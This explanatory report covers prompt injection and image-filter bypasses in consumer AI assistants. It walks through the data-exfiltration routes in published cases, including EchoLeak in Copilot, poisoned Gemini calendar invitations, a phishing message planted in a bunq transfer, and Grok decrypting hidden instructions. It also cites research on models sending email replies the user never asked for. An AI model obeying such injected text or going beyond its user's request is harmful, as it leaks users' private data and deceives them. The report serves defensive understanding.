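# Prompt injection and image safety filters in consumer AI assistants

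## How a consumer assistant handles a request

A consumer AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out small tasks for people who address it in ordinary language. Well-known examples are Apple's Siri AI, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Each is built around a large language model, which learns from a vast body of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives. Most current models also accept images. Ordinary software around the model collects its input, carries out actions and displays the result.

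Consumer AI assistants now read messages and web pages written by strangers, act on a user's private data and generate realistic images. Their makers have added safeguards, which can fail in two ways. The first is prompt injection, in which input makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or user's. The second is that a user's wording can get a request past a safety check even though the provider forbids the image it asks for. Following one ordinary request from start to finish makes both failures easier to understand.

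### From request to answer

Suppose a user types "summarise my unread email and add the dates to my calendar". The developer has already written standing instructions, called the system prompt, which describe in plain language what the assistant is for, how it should sound and what it should decline.

KNTS, in *Apple is making Siri AI say no more clearly*, relayed a report by the news site 9to5Mac that the second beta of iOS 27, Apple's current iPhone software, added an instruction to Siri AI's system prompt. If a user pastes a web address and asks for a summary, Siri should answer that it cannot access web pages, and should not suggest workarounds. Siri already could not open pasted links, so the instruction changed only the wording of its reply. Presumably the software gave the model no way to open the links. Withholding a function is a stronger security limit than telling the model not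 to use it, because the model may disregard an instruction but cannot use a function it does not have.

Next, the software adds the user's request and a list of tools. A tool is a function in ordinary software that the model may ask to use. Apple's *Secure your app* (2026), a conference session for developers, explains that the developer gives each tool a name, a description and a list of the details it needs, and the model uses these to work out what the tool does and how to call it. The email request needs two tools, one that fetches unread messages and one that creates calendar entries.

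The model itself cannot open a mailbox. It can only output a tool call, a request that software carry out an action, in the form of a short piece of structured text that names the tool and fills in the details. The software runs the function, puts the result in front of the model and runs the model again. For the email request this loop would typically turn three times:

1. The model reads the request and outputs a call for the unread messages.
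2. With the messages in front of it, the model outputs a call for each calendar entry.
3. Once the software reports that the entries exist, the model writes the summary that the user sees.

By the last turn, the model's context window holds the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the user's sentence, every unread email and the record of the model's earlier tool calls. The user wrote one line of this text, and strangers may have written most of the rest. Scientific American's *Apple's new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* points out that text from an email or a web page can reach the model in the same stream as the user's instructions.

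Security engineers therefore sort the contents of the context window by author. They treat text as untrusted if someone other than the user or developer could have written it. This includes emails and, less obviously, the calendar. Apple's session, which uses an imaginary social network for tea drinkers as its example, classes the user's calendar as untrusted because anyone can send an invitation. The assistant's own actions can also save untrusted text that enters the context window later. If the assistant copies a line from an email into a calendar entry today, that line will be in the context window the next time the user asks about the week ahead. Apple gives the example of a brewing timer, whose label could carry instructions into a later request.

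### Where checks can sit

A provider can place a check at four points along this path. The earliest is an input filter, which checks a request before the model acts on it. The filter is often a smaller model that only classifies text. Google checks retrieved material this way as well as the user's own words. According to Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*, Gemini may warn the user about suspicious content and then either use none of the material or leave out the suspicious part and answer from the rest. For example, a user who asks for a summary of an inbox containing one malicious message might get a summary that omits it, or no summary at all.

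When the user presses "send", the emails are not yet in the context window, so a filter that examined only the opening request would find a harmless sentence about email and dates. Apple's framework for app developers allows for this by letting a developer's code run before every pass of the model, both when a new request arrives and at each later turn of the loop.

Next, the model itself may refuse, because companies train their models to decline certain requests. This tendency is part of how the model behaves, not a separate component that an engineer could inspect or switch on. In its overview of the models behind Siri AI, Apple describes this kind of training in many languages and also mentions separate "guardrail models" for particular languages.

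An output filter checks the model's text or image before the user sees it. In the email example, it could stop an abusive summary or remove a suspicious link. It could not prevent the calendar entries, because the software creates them before the model finishes the summary.

In Apple's framework, a developer can insert code that runs after the model outputs a tool call but before the tool runs. If that code raises an error, the tool never runs. This is a deterministic defence, meaning that ordinary software enforces the rule regardless of what the model has read. Input filters and trained refusals are usually probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work but rely on a model's judgement. Apple advises developers to start with deterministic measures because their guarantees are easier to audit. The inserted code can detect a call to create a calendar entry, but it cannot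 determine whether the user wanted the entry, so it generally has to ask the user to confirm.

### An image request along the same path

Suppose the user attaches a photo and asks for a birthday card that shows their brother on the moon. The system prompt, the request and the photo enter the context window as before. In many products, the language model then writes a description of the picture and passes it to a separate image generator in a tool call, so the generator may receive different words from what the user typed.

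The assistant can stop a request at the same four points. An input filter can examine the request and the photo, the language model can decline, software can check the description on its way to the generator, and an output filter can examine the finished picture. An image safety filter is any of these checks meant to stop forbidden pictures. Checks on wording take little compute and run before the much heavier work of generation, but they can only predict what the picture will show, so some forbidden images get past them. Checks on the result examine the picture itself, but only after the provider has paid to generate it.

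The output filter also matters more for the card than for the email request. The card's possible harm is the picture itself, and the filter is the last chance to stop it before the user has a copy. The worst damage from the email request would come from an action, which an output filter would run too late to prevent.

Apple (2026) announced in June that a new model lets its image tool, Image Playground, produce photorealistic pictures, and that users can alter an image by describing the change they want. Every generated image carries a hidden watermark, called SynthID, that identifies it as AI-generated. The watermark helps people find out later where a picture came from, but it does not stop anyone from making the picture. Apple's overview of its models mentions guardrail models but does not specify whether they run before or after image generation.

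### On the device and in the cloud

Each of these steps can run on the user's phone or computer, or on a provider's servers in the cloud. An on-device model can keep the user's data on the device, but it has to fit into a phone's memory. A cloud model can be far larger, but the assistant has to send it the user's text and pictures. Gemini, Copilot, ChatGPT and Grok run mostly in the cloud.

Apple Intelligence is Apple's name for its AI features, including Siri AI. It is a hybrid, and Apple built five models for it with Google. A model's size is usually given in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

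| Model | Where it runs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | On the device | General tasks; 3 billion parameters |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On the most capable devices | Expressive voices and dictation; 20 billion parameters, of which 1 to 4 billion are active at a time |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Servers with Apple's own chips | General tasks too large for the device |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Servers with Apple's own chips | Image generation and editing |
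| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Google Cloud, on NVIDIA processors | Tool use and complex reasoning |

According to an Apple privacy notice that predates these five models, a model on the device first checks whether the device can complete the task. If it can't, the device sends only the data relevant to the request to Private Cloud Compute, a server system that Apple designed so that personal data is neither stored nor accessible to anyone, including Apple.

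The email request would probably run partly on the phone and partly in the cloud. Apple (2026) describes a "system orchestrator" that connects Siri AI to an index of the user's content and to a set of app actions, both of which work entirely on the device. Apple assigns demanding tool use to its largest cloud model. The phone would then look up the messages and create the calendar entries, while the model that reads the messages and outputs the tool calls would run in a Google data centre.

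Apple has put much effort into securing that last leg. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that its devices trust only server software that Apple has cryptographically approved, and commits Apple to publishing that software for outside inspection. When the company announced this in June 2026, it was still phasing in the full set of protections on Google's machines. These measures address who else might see the data, but they have little bearing on prompt injection, because a malicious email passes through a secure channel intact and, as Scientific American observes, encryption cannot stop an assistant from misusing access that it already has.

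### What the assistants can reach

The harm that a misled assistant can do depends on what it can read and what actions it can take. Siri AI has unusually wide access because it is part of the operating system. It can search a user's messages, emails and photos, answer questions about whatever is on the screen or in view of the camera, and look up current information on the web. It can also draft emails, edit and share photos and, in the United States, split a bill through Apple's payment service. Other companies' apps can let it use their content and perform actions in them. Siri now shares an interface with the phone's search function, according to *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access* (Klosowski, 2026), a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Someone who pulls down on the screen to find an app therefore also invokes Siri.

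Apple released Siri AI to the public in its software updates of September 14, 2026, still labeled a beta. It added French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish in October. The assistant remains unavailable on iPhones, iPads and watches in the European Union, according to an October statement quoted by the software developer Michael Tsai in *Siri AI Adds Languages* (2026).

Gemini can summarise a user's email and, on Android phones, read out or summarise notifications. Notifications often contain messages from private chat apps, and EFF complains that neither Google nor Apple documents clearly enough what happens to that text. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the office version of Copilot, draws on a user's email and documents when it answers. ChatGPT searches the web, reads uploaded files and pictures, generates images and can use email and calendar accounts that a user links to it. Grok, which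 is part of the social network X, reads public posts there and generates and edits images.

There are more consumer assistants than these five. Apple's *What's new in AI & machine learning* invites developers to build the company's on-device model, or cloud models such as Claude and Gemini, into their own apps. Each app has its own system prompt, tools and checks, and the developer of a recipe app may have far less security experience than Apple or Google.

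### Two adversaries

One person who may try to defeat these safeguards is an outsider who has no access to the user's device or account and attacks the user through content such as an email, an invitation, a web page or a picture. The outsider may want to exfiltrate private data, which means sending it to someone who should not have it, or to make the assistant spend money or delete files. The programmer Simon Willison coined the phrase "lethal trifecta" for the three conditions that together put a user in most danger: the assistant can read private data, takes in untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside world. Apple's session widens the last condition to any action with side effects, since an attacker who cannot steal a photo may still be able to delete it.

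The second adversary is the user, who attempts a jailbreak by trying to make the model produce what its provider forbids. The person harmed may be a third party with no part in the conversation, such as the brother in the birthday card example if the user had asked for a degrading picture of him instead of a card. He has no account with the provider, would see no warning, and might never learn that the picture exists.

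Google and Apple group these attacks differently. Google's help page counts both hostile queries that an attacker types directly and malicious content that the attacker shares with someone else as prompt injection. Apple's session on securing apps covers only external attackers and leaves attempts to get around a model's guardrails to other guidance. Apple's division is more useful for judging defences, because a measure that works against one adversary can be useless against the other. For example, asking the user to confirm an action can work well against an outsider, since the user has good reason to refuse a payment they never requested, but it doesn't stop a user who wants a forbidden picture, because that user will press "yes".

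## What prompt injection is and why models fall for it

The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022 and describes input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Riley Goodside had just shown that OpenAI's GPT-3 would abandon a translation task if the text contained an instruction, even when the developer's prompt warned against this. Willison (2022) named the weakness the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and explained that it mattered for real products because developers were joining their own instructions to whatever a user typed and sending the model both as a single piece of text.

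In those early examples the attacker typed straight into the product. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described the indirect form, in which the attacker puts instructions in a web page, email or document and waits for somebody else's assistant to retrieve them. The attacker needs no account with the provider, and a single page can affect everyone whose assistant reads it. The attack worked on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on applications the researchers had built. Indirect prompt injection is the main concern for consumer assistants because the victim is the user, who may only have asked for a summary. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines all prompt injection as a third party misleading the model.

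### Jailbreaks, false information and SQL injection

In a jailbreak, the user is the adversary. Willison (2024) complained that people kept calling jailbreaks prompt injection. He reserves "prompt injection" for attacks that depend on joining trusted and untrusted text, and defines jailbreaks as attacks on the safety filters built into the model, according to the definitions reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*. However, the security company Pillar Security reports that two standard catalogues of threats, OWASP's and MITRE's, classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection.

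Prompt injection resembles jailbreaking when a user types something that overrides the system prompt. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, call this direct prompt injection and distinguish it from a jailbreak by whether anyone could properly make the request. A customer who persuades a shop's assistant to reveal its pricing method has overridden the developer, but an auditor might be entitled to the same answer. In a jailbreak, the user asks for something the model should refuse to everyone. Confusing the two matters in practice because developers who think prompt injection means coaxing a chatbot into saying something embarrassing tend to see it as the model vendor's problem and leave their own products vulnerable.

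Ordinary misinformation also differs from prompt injection. An assistant that repeats the wrong opening hours from a restaurant's website has still consulted the right source for that question. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) defines outside content as an injection when it tries to influence a decision that its source has no authority to settle. The restaurant has authority over its own opening hours but not over the user's bookings elsewhere, so text on its website that tried to get an assistant to cancel those bookings would be an injection.

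The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Programs use the language SQL to query databases. If a careless program pastes a visitor's input into an SQL command, the visitor can type something that the database will execute. Parameterised queries solve the problem by sending the command and the input separately, so the database never interprets the input as a command. Willison hoped for an equivalent for language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) admitted to having no reliable remedy. By April 2023, Willison thought the two-slot design would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the models then available.

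The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) once suggested that prompt injection might be the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). In December 2025, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by NCSC technical director David C, argued that the comparison had become dangerous. A database handles commands and values differently, so a fix can enforce that difference. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the text so far, so it has no separate handling of instructions for a fix to protect.

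David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Engineers can usually fix this flaw in an ordinary program, but on this view they can only make a language model's confusion rarer and limit the damage. A language model may therefore be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

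### Why the model alone cannot guarantee the boundary

The argument that this weakness is built in has three premises:

1. Instructions and data reach the model in one stream of text.
2. The model learned statistically, from examples, which parts of the stream to obey.
3. A useful assistant must sometimes act on what it reads.

The conclusion is that a model cannot, by itself, guarantee that an outsider's text will never direct it. Each premise has a serious objection.

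Software wraps each part of the context window in markers that give its role, such as system prompt, user or tool output. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models rely on these markers. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels, then trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the words were identical, the classifier could learn only the label's effect on that activity.

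The researchers then applied the classifier to a short conversation about gardening. It gave passages in the style of the model's private reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning when the labels were correct, 83% when the labels were removed, and 85% when the entire conversation was labelled as the user's words. In further tests, text written in a user's style but labelled as tool output still registered mostly as the user's. Style and label affected the same signal inside these models, and style had the stronger effect when the two conflicted.

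This confusion also predicted whether attacks would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, 2% succeeded where the classifier measured the least confusion and 70% where it measured the most. The method needs access to a model's internals, so outsiders can't repeat it on most commercial assistants. But the result suggests that labels help without always working because they are more text in the same stream, and the model weighs them along with everything else.

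**Companies train models to rank the roles by authority.** Models are supposed to put the system prompt above the user, and to treat a web page as information rather than instructions. This training has a clear effect. When Ye and colleagues hid a standard injection in a web page that an agent had to summarise, most models followed it in at most 2% of runs, and the worst model did so in 26%.

A model may resist an injected instruction because it recognises that the text comes from a web page, or because the text resembles attacks from its training. Only the first protects against a new kind of attack, and Ye and colleagues argue that current models rely largely on the second. In either case, training gives the model only a tendency to resist. A parameterised database query keeps data separate from commands for every possible input, whereas no one has shown that a model's trained ranking of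 instruction sources holds beyond the inputs tested.

**More capable models may stop falling for prompt injection.** The best evidence is a test that Anthropic commissioned of its programming agent, Claude Code, using versions available in July 2026. The agent ran in a mode that checks actions automatically instead of asking the user to approve each one. Willison reported that none of 720 attack attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models.

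That is a large improvement, but zero successes in 720 attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, at the 95% confidence level, even if the attempts had been independent random samples of what attackers do. The attempts came from only 72 scenarios, and attackers do not choose at random, but look for whatever works and repeat it. Willison, who regards 99% as a failing grade in security, asked for independent confirmation. In late August, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) relayed a security researcher's report of an attack on the same product that worked about 80% of the time.

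Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) found a similar gap in an earlier experiment, reported in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. Their prepared emails misled an email assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in under 1% of cases, but an automated attacker that could revise its emails after each failure succeeded in 96.7%. A low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence that an assistant can resist an attacker who adapts.

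**Treating everything an assistant reads as mere information works for some tasks but not others.** An assistant that only summarises has no need to obey anything in the text, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that separating data from instructions suits simple uses. Other tasks are harder because the correct outcome depends on what the outside text reports. Their example is an email that requests a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. The email contains no suspicious command, and the right response depends on whether the approval is real. An assistant that disregards such statements will refuse genuine claims along with false ones.

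From this they argue that the problem has no complete solution. If nothing the assistant can check distinguishes a genuine approval from one an attacker has invented, it must pay with the same probability, *p*, in both cases. It then pays the fraudulent claim with probability *p* and blocks the genuine one with probability 1 − *p*. These two error rates always add up to 1, so an assistant that falls for the fraud only 5% of the time also turns away 95% of the honest claimants in that position. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because the assistant lacks evidence that reasoning can't supply.

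The proof does not show that such pairs always exist. The assistant can tell the two situations apart if it can look up the approval in the employer's records, verify a digital signature or ask the user. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect indistinguishable cases to become more common as assistants work with less supervision, but this prediction is not part of the proof.

Despite these objections, a model can't be guaranteed to resist prompt injection. This conclusion doesn't establish how often attacks succeed. It also applies only to the model, so a rule enforced by ordinary software could still hold regardless of what the model has read.

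OpenAI takes a similar view, saying that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). Social engineering is the manipulation of people through plausible stories, and The Decoder called the comparison misleading. The comparison does fit how the attacks have changed. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering more than blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions. But the comparison understates the scale. A con artist usually has to persuade each victim separately, while millions of people may use the same model, so an attack that works on one person's assistant has a good chance of working on another's.

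### Hard cases

Wording alone doesn't show whether a text is an attack. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) gives examples from three major benchmarks in which the same words are a legitimate request in one context and an attack in another. Siu and colleagues' test for an indirect prompt injection requires both that an instruction from an unauthenticated source led to the action and that the action does not serve the task the user set.

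If a user asks for a summary of an email that requests a reply by Friday, the assistant should report the deadline, because the sender's request is addressed to the user. If the assistant sends a reply on its own, it has treated that request as an instruction to itself. Even if the sender is honest, this is the same mistake that an attacker would exploit. The reply would have been correct if the user had asked the assistant to answer anything urgent.

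Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested almost exactly this case. They wrote 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed only in one clause, which either claimed that the assistant already had authority to act or made an ordinary request. When the user had asked only for a summary, Meta's Llama 3.3 model still sent a reply to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8% of the ordinary ones. The false claim made little difference, because the model often went beyond the user's request even when the email didn't try to deceive it.

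The same experiment shows the limits of checking an email in isolation. Two of Meta's injection detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the two versions apart, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. That is unsurprising, since Meta built them to spot the vocabulary of an attack, which neither version contained. To judge whether a claim of authority was false, a detector would need information about what the user had authorised.

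When a user says "do what this note says", they deliberately hand some control to outside text. Siu and colleagues discuss the example of a recipe from a website. The assistant can legitimately follow the recipe's oven temperature, because that instruction serves the user's task even though a stranger wrote it. But if the recipe also specifies which of the user's payment cards the assistant should use for the ingredients, they count this as a violation, because only the user may choose the card.

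That verdict seems right, but it does not follow from their formula, which allows an outside source to direct an action whenever the action serves the user's task. They stipulate that paying with the named card does serve it. Zhang and colleagues' authority test handles the example better, because it lets a recipe determine the oven temperature but not the method of payment. By the same reasoning, "do what this note says" covers errands the user could reasonably expect to find in the note, but not a request for the user's bank statements.

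The assistant still has to infer those limits, and current models do so unevenly. In another of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments, a user let the assistant act on one kind of request from a particular person, who then asked for something outside that permission. Three leading models carried out 30% to 36% of these requests when there were no earlier exchanges. After a history of ordinary, permitted requests, the rates fell to 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about 24% for both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4.

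**Prompt injection can change an assistant's result without giving it a command.** Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, built a benchmark for this problem. In one case, the user asks an assistant to settle a dispute over a damaged item and says that the platform's order record determines the refund. The record allows $899.99, but the buyer's evidence cites a false policy that would raise the amount to $1,074.99. The assistant may refund too much while still doing its assigned task, even if the buyer never tells it to do anything. If the user had asked only what reason the buyer gave, a false story about the damage would have been misinformation rather than injection, because the buyer is the right source for that answer.

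The authority test covers the inflated refund, which a definition limited to instructions would miss, but applying the test requires knowing who was entitled to decide what. The benchmark makes this easy by having the user name the deciding source in every case, which users seldom do in practice. Even so, two people who independently checked the 111 draft cases agreed only 84.7% of the time on whether a case met the authority condition, the lowest agreement for any of the three conditions. The researchers then revised or dropped the doubtful cases, leaving 90.

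They tested five models on these cases, varying the topic of the planted text while keeping the harmful outcome the same. The table gives average attack success rates, first without a defence and then with one that detects and removes suspicious passages.

| What the planted text addresses | No defence | With detection and removal |
|---|---|---|
| The goal the assistant should pursue | 15.0% | 2.4% |
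| The rule for making the decision | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| The consequences of an action | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| Which actions are available | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| The meaning of a figure or record | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| The current facts | 18.6% | 12.1% |

The attacks in the first row are closest to the classic injected command, and the defence stopped most of them. It was much less effective against false statements about facts and records, which look like the ordinary evidence the assistant is supposed to read. Older benchmarks consist mainly of attacks like those in the first row, so a good score on them can overstate how well a defence will work. None of the five models was from the latest generation, and newer ones may have lower rates throughout.

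### What a successful injection can do

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes the three things an attacker needs to steal data through an AI assistant: private data, untrusted content that lets the attacker reach the assistant, and a channel to the outside world. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. An assistant that manages email can easily have all three, because the mailbox is private, anyone can write to it, and the assistant can send messages. Willison generally finds the outgoing channel the easiest to close, since an assistant that could not read the user's data or the outside world would be of little use. Closing it completely is still hard, because even a request for a web page or a picture can carry information to whoever runs the server.

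Apple's wider version of the trifecta also covers actions such as deleting a photo, because an attacker may want something other than theft. Some harm requires no action. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that a manipulated assistant can give a false summary of a document or hide certain sources, and users may trust its confident tone more than the page itself.

For injections that lead to an action, Apple distinguishes two effects. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the details of an action the assistant was already going to take. For example, a user asks the assistant to send a message to their mother, and the injection causes it to send the message to the attacker instead. (Elsewhere in machine learning, "data poisoning" usually means tampering with a model's training data.) In action poisoning, the attacker changes which action the assistant takes. For example, a user asks for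 a summary of an email, and the assistant instead opens a malicious web page, passing along the email's contents in the address.

The distinction affects which checks can work. Summarising an email does not normally involve opening a web page, so software that limits each task to the tools it needs could block Apple's second example. It would let through the misdirected message and the inflated refund, because the user asked for those actions and only the recipient or the amount is wrong. Zhang and colleagues tried two defences that compare tool calls with a plan or policy derived from the user's request. In a detailed test on two models, these blocked fewer than 10% of the tampered calls. To catch the rest, a check would have to establish whether the recipient or the amount came from someone entitled to set it.

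## Published prompt injection cases in cloud assistants

Since early 2025, researchers have used prompt injection to make assistants from Microsoft, Google, xAI and the online bank bunq leak private data or deceive their users. In most cases, the researchers told the company before publishing. These demonstrations show how an attack can get through a finished product with its safeguards switched on, but they are weak evidence of how often criminals succeed. Most of the attacks combine the three conditions of the lethal trifecta.

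### An email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, Aim Labs, a team at the security company Aim Security, found EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Aim Labs describes it in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025). A company's Copilot answers only employees, so an outsider could not query it but could email an employee.

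When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it searched their mailbox, documents and Teams chats for relevant material. If the search retrieved the attacker's email, the instructions in it led Copilot to take the most sensitive information in its context window and put it into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser requested the image automatically, which sent the information to the attacker's server.

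"Zero-click" means that the victim did not have to open the email or click on anything. They did have to ask Copilot something that caused it to retrieve the email, and Aim Labs found ways to make retrieval more likely.

Microsoft had three safeguards along this route. A classifier meant to catch injections passed the email because it read like an ordinary request to an employee. A filter that removed outside links and images from Copilot's answers missed some ways of writing them. A browser rule let images load only from approved domains, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch content from an outside address.

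The link filter and the browser rule were deterministic defences that failed because they had gaps. Once found, such gaps are easier to repair than a model's judgement.

Ravia calls the underlying fault an "LLM scope violation", because text from outside the organisation directed the model to data inside it without the user's consent. A classifier that examines only the email can easily miss this, since the request sounded ordinary and was dangerous only when combined with files the sender had no right to see.

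Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. According to *EchoLeak*, a George Washington University case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025), the changes reportedly included an option to keep outside correspondence away from Copilot in some contexts. That option makes Copilot less useful, because many questions about a mailbox concern messages from outsiders.

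Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first real-world exploit of its kind, in the sense that businesses were using the vulnerable product. Microsoft told Aim Labs that the flaw had affected no customers.

### Calendar invitations read by Gemini

Nassi, Cohen and Yair injected prompts into Google's Gemini through emails and calendar invitations (*Invitation Is All You Need!*, 2025). The attacker needed only a smartphone, basic skills and the victim's email address, according to Expert Insights' *Google's Gemini AI Agent Tricked By Malicious Calendar Invites*. The attack took effect when the user asked Gemini about their messages or schedule, which brought the attacker's text into the context window.

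Gemini could operate home automation devices, and the researchers also used it to trigger actions in other apps on the user's device. The attacks could therefore cause harm without stealing data.

The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical risk. This figure is not an attack success rate. After they accounted for Google's defences, they rated the remaining risk as very low to medium.

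In a statement quoted by Evoke Security (2025), Google listed three changes: more confirmations before sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers to detect injections. It also paid the researchers a bounty. Google called their techniques "theoretical" in the same statement, whereas the paper's subtitle calls the attacks practical and dangerous. The researchers' view is better supported, because they attacked an assistant that the public was already using, even if nobody had reported a victim.

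In January 2026, Google again had to fix how Gemini handled invitations. According to TechBriefly's *Google patches critical Gemini flaw that turned invites into attack vectors* (2026), researchers at Miggo Security had put instructions in an event's description. When the victim asked about their schedule, Gemini loaded all the relevant events, including that one, and leaked private calendar data through the description of a calendar event. Stricter handling of web addresses would probably not have helped, because the data left through the calendar itself.

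### A two-cent transfer at bunq

An injection can also arrive in a bank transfer. bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers, offers an assistant in its app that answers questions about a customer's account. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, April 2026) showed that an attacker could give the assistant instructions by sending the customer €0.02 and writing them in the transfer's description.

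The customer then had to ask a routine question, such as what their recent transactions were. The assistant fetched the records, read the description, and displayed a phishing message that looked like a request from the bank to log in again. Because the assistant had access to the customer's account data, such a message could mention real payments.

In this demonstration, the assistant gave the customer convincing but false information inside the bank's own app. The assistant did not steal anything or move money itself; the theft would have come afterwards, if the customer had believed the information.

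bunq already had guardrails. Vissers and Van hamme, whose company Blue41 tested the assistant, found that these caught a crude injection with high confidence but had difficulty telling a more careful one from ordinary transaction data. They discussed several remedies with the bank, including keeping unneeded transaction fields out of the context window and restricting links in the assistant's answers, and then confirmed with the bank that its changes had resolved the problem. They did not specify which remedies bunq adopted.

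A payment reference is a message from a stranger, though few customers would think of it as one, and software developers did not design it to hold instructions. The same is true of merchant names and support tickets, which an assistant may also retrieve.

### Three more Copilot disclosures in 2026

Many of the published cases involve Microsoft's assistants. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, May 2026) relays a report on a version of Copilot that carries out longer tasks. This version could email the user's own inbox without approval. The email could contain an outside image, and opening it would trigger a request to the attacker's server, as in EchoLeak. That request could carry a link that let the attacker download the user's files without logging in.

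SearchLeak, which followed in June, could expose emails, security codes and files from the business version of Copilot after one click on a link, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026). The attack combined prompt injection with two conventional web flaws. Microsoft has fixed the vulnerability, which the security company Varonis rated critical. Microsoft scored it 6.5 out of 10 because the victim had to click.

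The third disclosure, in August, concerned passwords. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a link that opened Copilot in the victim's signed-in session with the attacker's request already filled in. An undocumented setting in the link made Copilot run the request immediately. The researchers learned of the setting from a Copilot response on why such an attack could not work.

The request could make Copilot search any Gmail, Google Drive, calendar or OneDrive account that the user had connected. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email that contained a password. To get the data out, the researchers used Copilot's ability to summarise web pages. They had it put mailbox data into a web address and then fetch that address, which sent the data to the server's operator.

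Unlike in EchoLeak, the attacker's words in this attack arrived as the user's own request, so a model that ignored all instructions in emails and web pages would still have followed them. The mistake was in ordinary software, which treated opening a link as if the user had typed a question and pressed "enter". Microsoft could fix that completely without making the model better at recognising injections.

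Varonis also found an indirect route, in which the user asked Copilot to summarise a malicious web page. Instructions in the page could make Copilot save the attacker's text to its memory, the store of notes about a user that it consults in later conversations. The summary looked normal to the user. The saved text continued to affect Copilot until the user found and deleted it, even if they changed their password. In one demonstration, Varonis used altered memory to make Copilot say that a known security flaw posed no risk.

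Sources disagree about which product was at fault. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) refers to the business version, but Varonis names Copilot Personal, and Notebookcheck also identifies the consumer app. Varonis is the more reliable source because it discovered the problem.

### A web page summarised by Grok

Two days after the CoSnitch disclosure, the security company Adversa AI published an attack on Grok that still worked. According to Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), the user only had to ask Grok to summarise a web page. Grok then sent out the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and everything they had typed in the conversation by opening a web address that contained this data. In the demonstration, Grok did not ask for confirmation or give any warning.

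The page's instructions were encrypted when they passed the security check, and Grok then decrypted them with its own tool for running code. In *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more*, Arntz (2026) compares this to a message in a language that the check cannot read but the assistant can translate.

Adversa AI argues that Grok also trusted the decrypted text more because it appeared as the output of a program Grok had just run. This would fit Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge a text's origin by more than its label. But Adversa AI tested Grok from the outside, so it could observe that the attack worked but not how the model weighed the text.

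A conversation is less than a mailbox, but it can be just as private. Adversa AI's demonstration used one about the user's health.

The company also used encrypted text to jailbreak Gemini. It did not report this to Google, whose programme for reporting security flaws excludes jailbreaks. It found that the jailbreak's success rate had fallen sharply by August.

### How quickly the companies responded

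Five of the cases have enough dates to compare.

| Case | Company told | Fix | Details published |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | June 2025 |
| Gemini invitations | February 2025 | Google described its defences in June 2025 | August 2025 |
| bunq | Date not published | By April 29, 2026 | April 29, 2026 |
| CoSnitch | December 2025 | August 18, 2026 | August 18, 2026 |
| Grok | June 3, 2026 | None by August 19, 2026 | August 20, 2026 |

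Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak and eight to fix CoSnitch. According to Adversa AI, xAI acknowledged the Grok report but gave no timetable, and did not reply to further messages on August 4 and 10. Adversa AI then published a warning but withheld the working attack.

The provider of a cloud assistant can fix it for every user at once, but users can't do much until then. With EchoLeak, Ravia knew of no setting that would have prevented the attack.

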